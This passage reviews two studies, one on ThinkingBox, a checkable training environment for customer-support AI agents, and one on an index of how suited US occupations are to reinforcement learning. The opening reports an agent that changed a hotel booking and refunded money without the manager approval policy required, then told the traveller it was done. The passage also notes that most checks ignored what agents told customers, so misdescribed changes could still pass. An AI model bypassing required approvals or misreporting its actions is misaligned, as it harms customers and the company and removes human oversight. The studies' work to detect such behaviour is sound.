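In *ThinkingBox*, Microsoft researchers Kundu and Milletari (2026) turned a real-world result from office work into one that can be checked. In one example, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. The traveller would probably have given it a thumbs up even though it had broken the policy.

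Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe the system, ThinkingBox, that catches such errors. They started from confidential records of real support cases and rebuilt the workflows with invented companies and customers. The agent can read and change the company's records, and a language model plays the customer. When the agent finishes, software compares the database with the correct final state. If m checks apply, each worth 1 or 0, the reward is their product:

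R = c₁ · c₂ ⋯ c_m

One missing, wrong or extra change to the database makes the reward zero. The agent can take any route to the correct state, and the developer can restore the database and let the agent try again.

The researchers trained the model on 187 tasks that weren't in the 507-task test. They first ran the untrained model on a larger set and dropped tasks it nearly always passed or failed, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with identical results. The table shows the average success rate over 20 attempts at each test task.

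| Department | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Hotel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| All tasks | 51.7% | 60.8% |

The overall gain is about four times its standard error. The trained model did slightly better than the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra, at 58.3%, and in the hotel example the trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks the model passed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107, but the paper's figure for the untrained model works out at about 55 tasks, so the number may have either doubled or nearly tripled. Even the best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, passed every attempt on fewer than half of the tasks.

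This is good evidence that skills carry over to new tasks of a similar kind, but it provides little evidence about whether they carry over to work without a checkable result. Li and colleagues kept only tasks with a single correct final state and excluded cases with several defensible solutions, such as how generously to compensate an angry guest. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks also didn't cover what the agent told the customer, so an agent could pass by making the right change even if it described the change wrongly. The simulated customers always cooperated and never misremembered anything.

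The method transfers only partly to live work. A firm could check its real records for rule violations, such as a room change made without a manager's approval. But nobody has written down the correct final state for a new request, and working it out may take as long as doing the task.

### Scoring whole occupations

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure how suitable every occupation in the United States is for reinforcement learning. They used a government database of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. A language model first decided whether each task needed a physical body, and 44% of the tasks did and scored zero. It rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. The average S̄ becomes a score from 0 to 100:

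score = 100 × (S̄ − 1) / 9

The model rated each task in the context of its occupation. Drafting correspondence, for example, gets different scores for a legal secretary, who mostly follows templates, and a chief executive, whose letters may decide a company's strategy. Data entry keyers had the highest average, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Executives had the lowest average of any seniority level, which fits the bottom row of the comparison table above.

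Weighting the eight features equally is questionable. A task that scores 10 on seven of them and 1 on verification gets 87.5, even though nobody could reliably tell whether the agent had done it well. This may partly explain why mental health counsellors score slightly above the median, though the many physical jobs that score near zero also pull the median down. None of the features directly measures how much the result depends on the agent, so the index could overrate work such as trading.

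Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index of how easily AI can practise tasks with an older index of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two had a correlation of 0.91 across all occupations but only 0.38 among tasks that don't need a body, so most of the agreement came from both indices giving physical work low scores. For digital work, what AI can speed up seems to be quite different from what it can easily practise. Editors and physicists, for instance, score high on the older index and low on the newer one.

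The researchers have not tested the index against actual AI progress, and they leave a comparison with observed automation to later work. Three language models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but they may share misconceptions about the jobs. A direct test would be to keep today's scores and check in a year or two whether models had improved most on the tasks with the highest scores. The scores would also need updating, because a task can become much easier to simulate once AI can build the simulator, as computer use illustrates.
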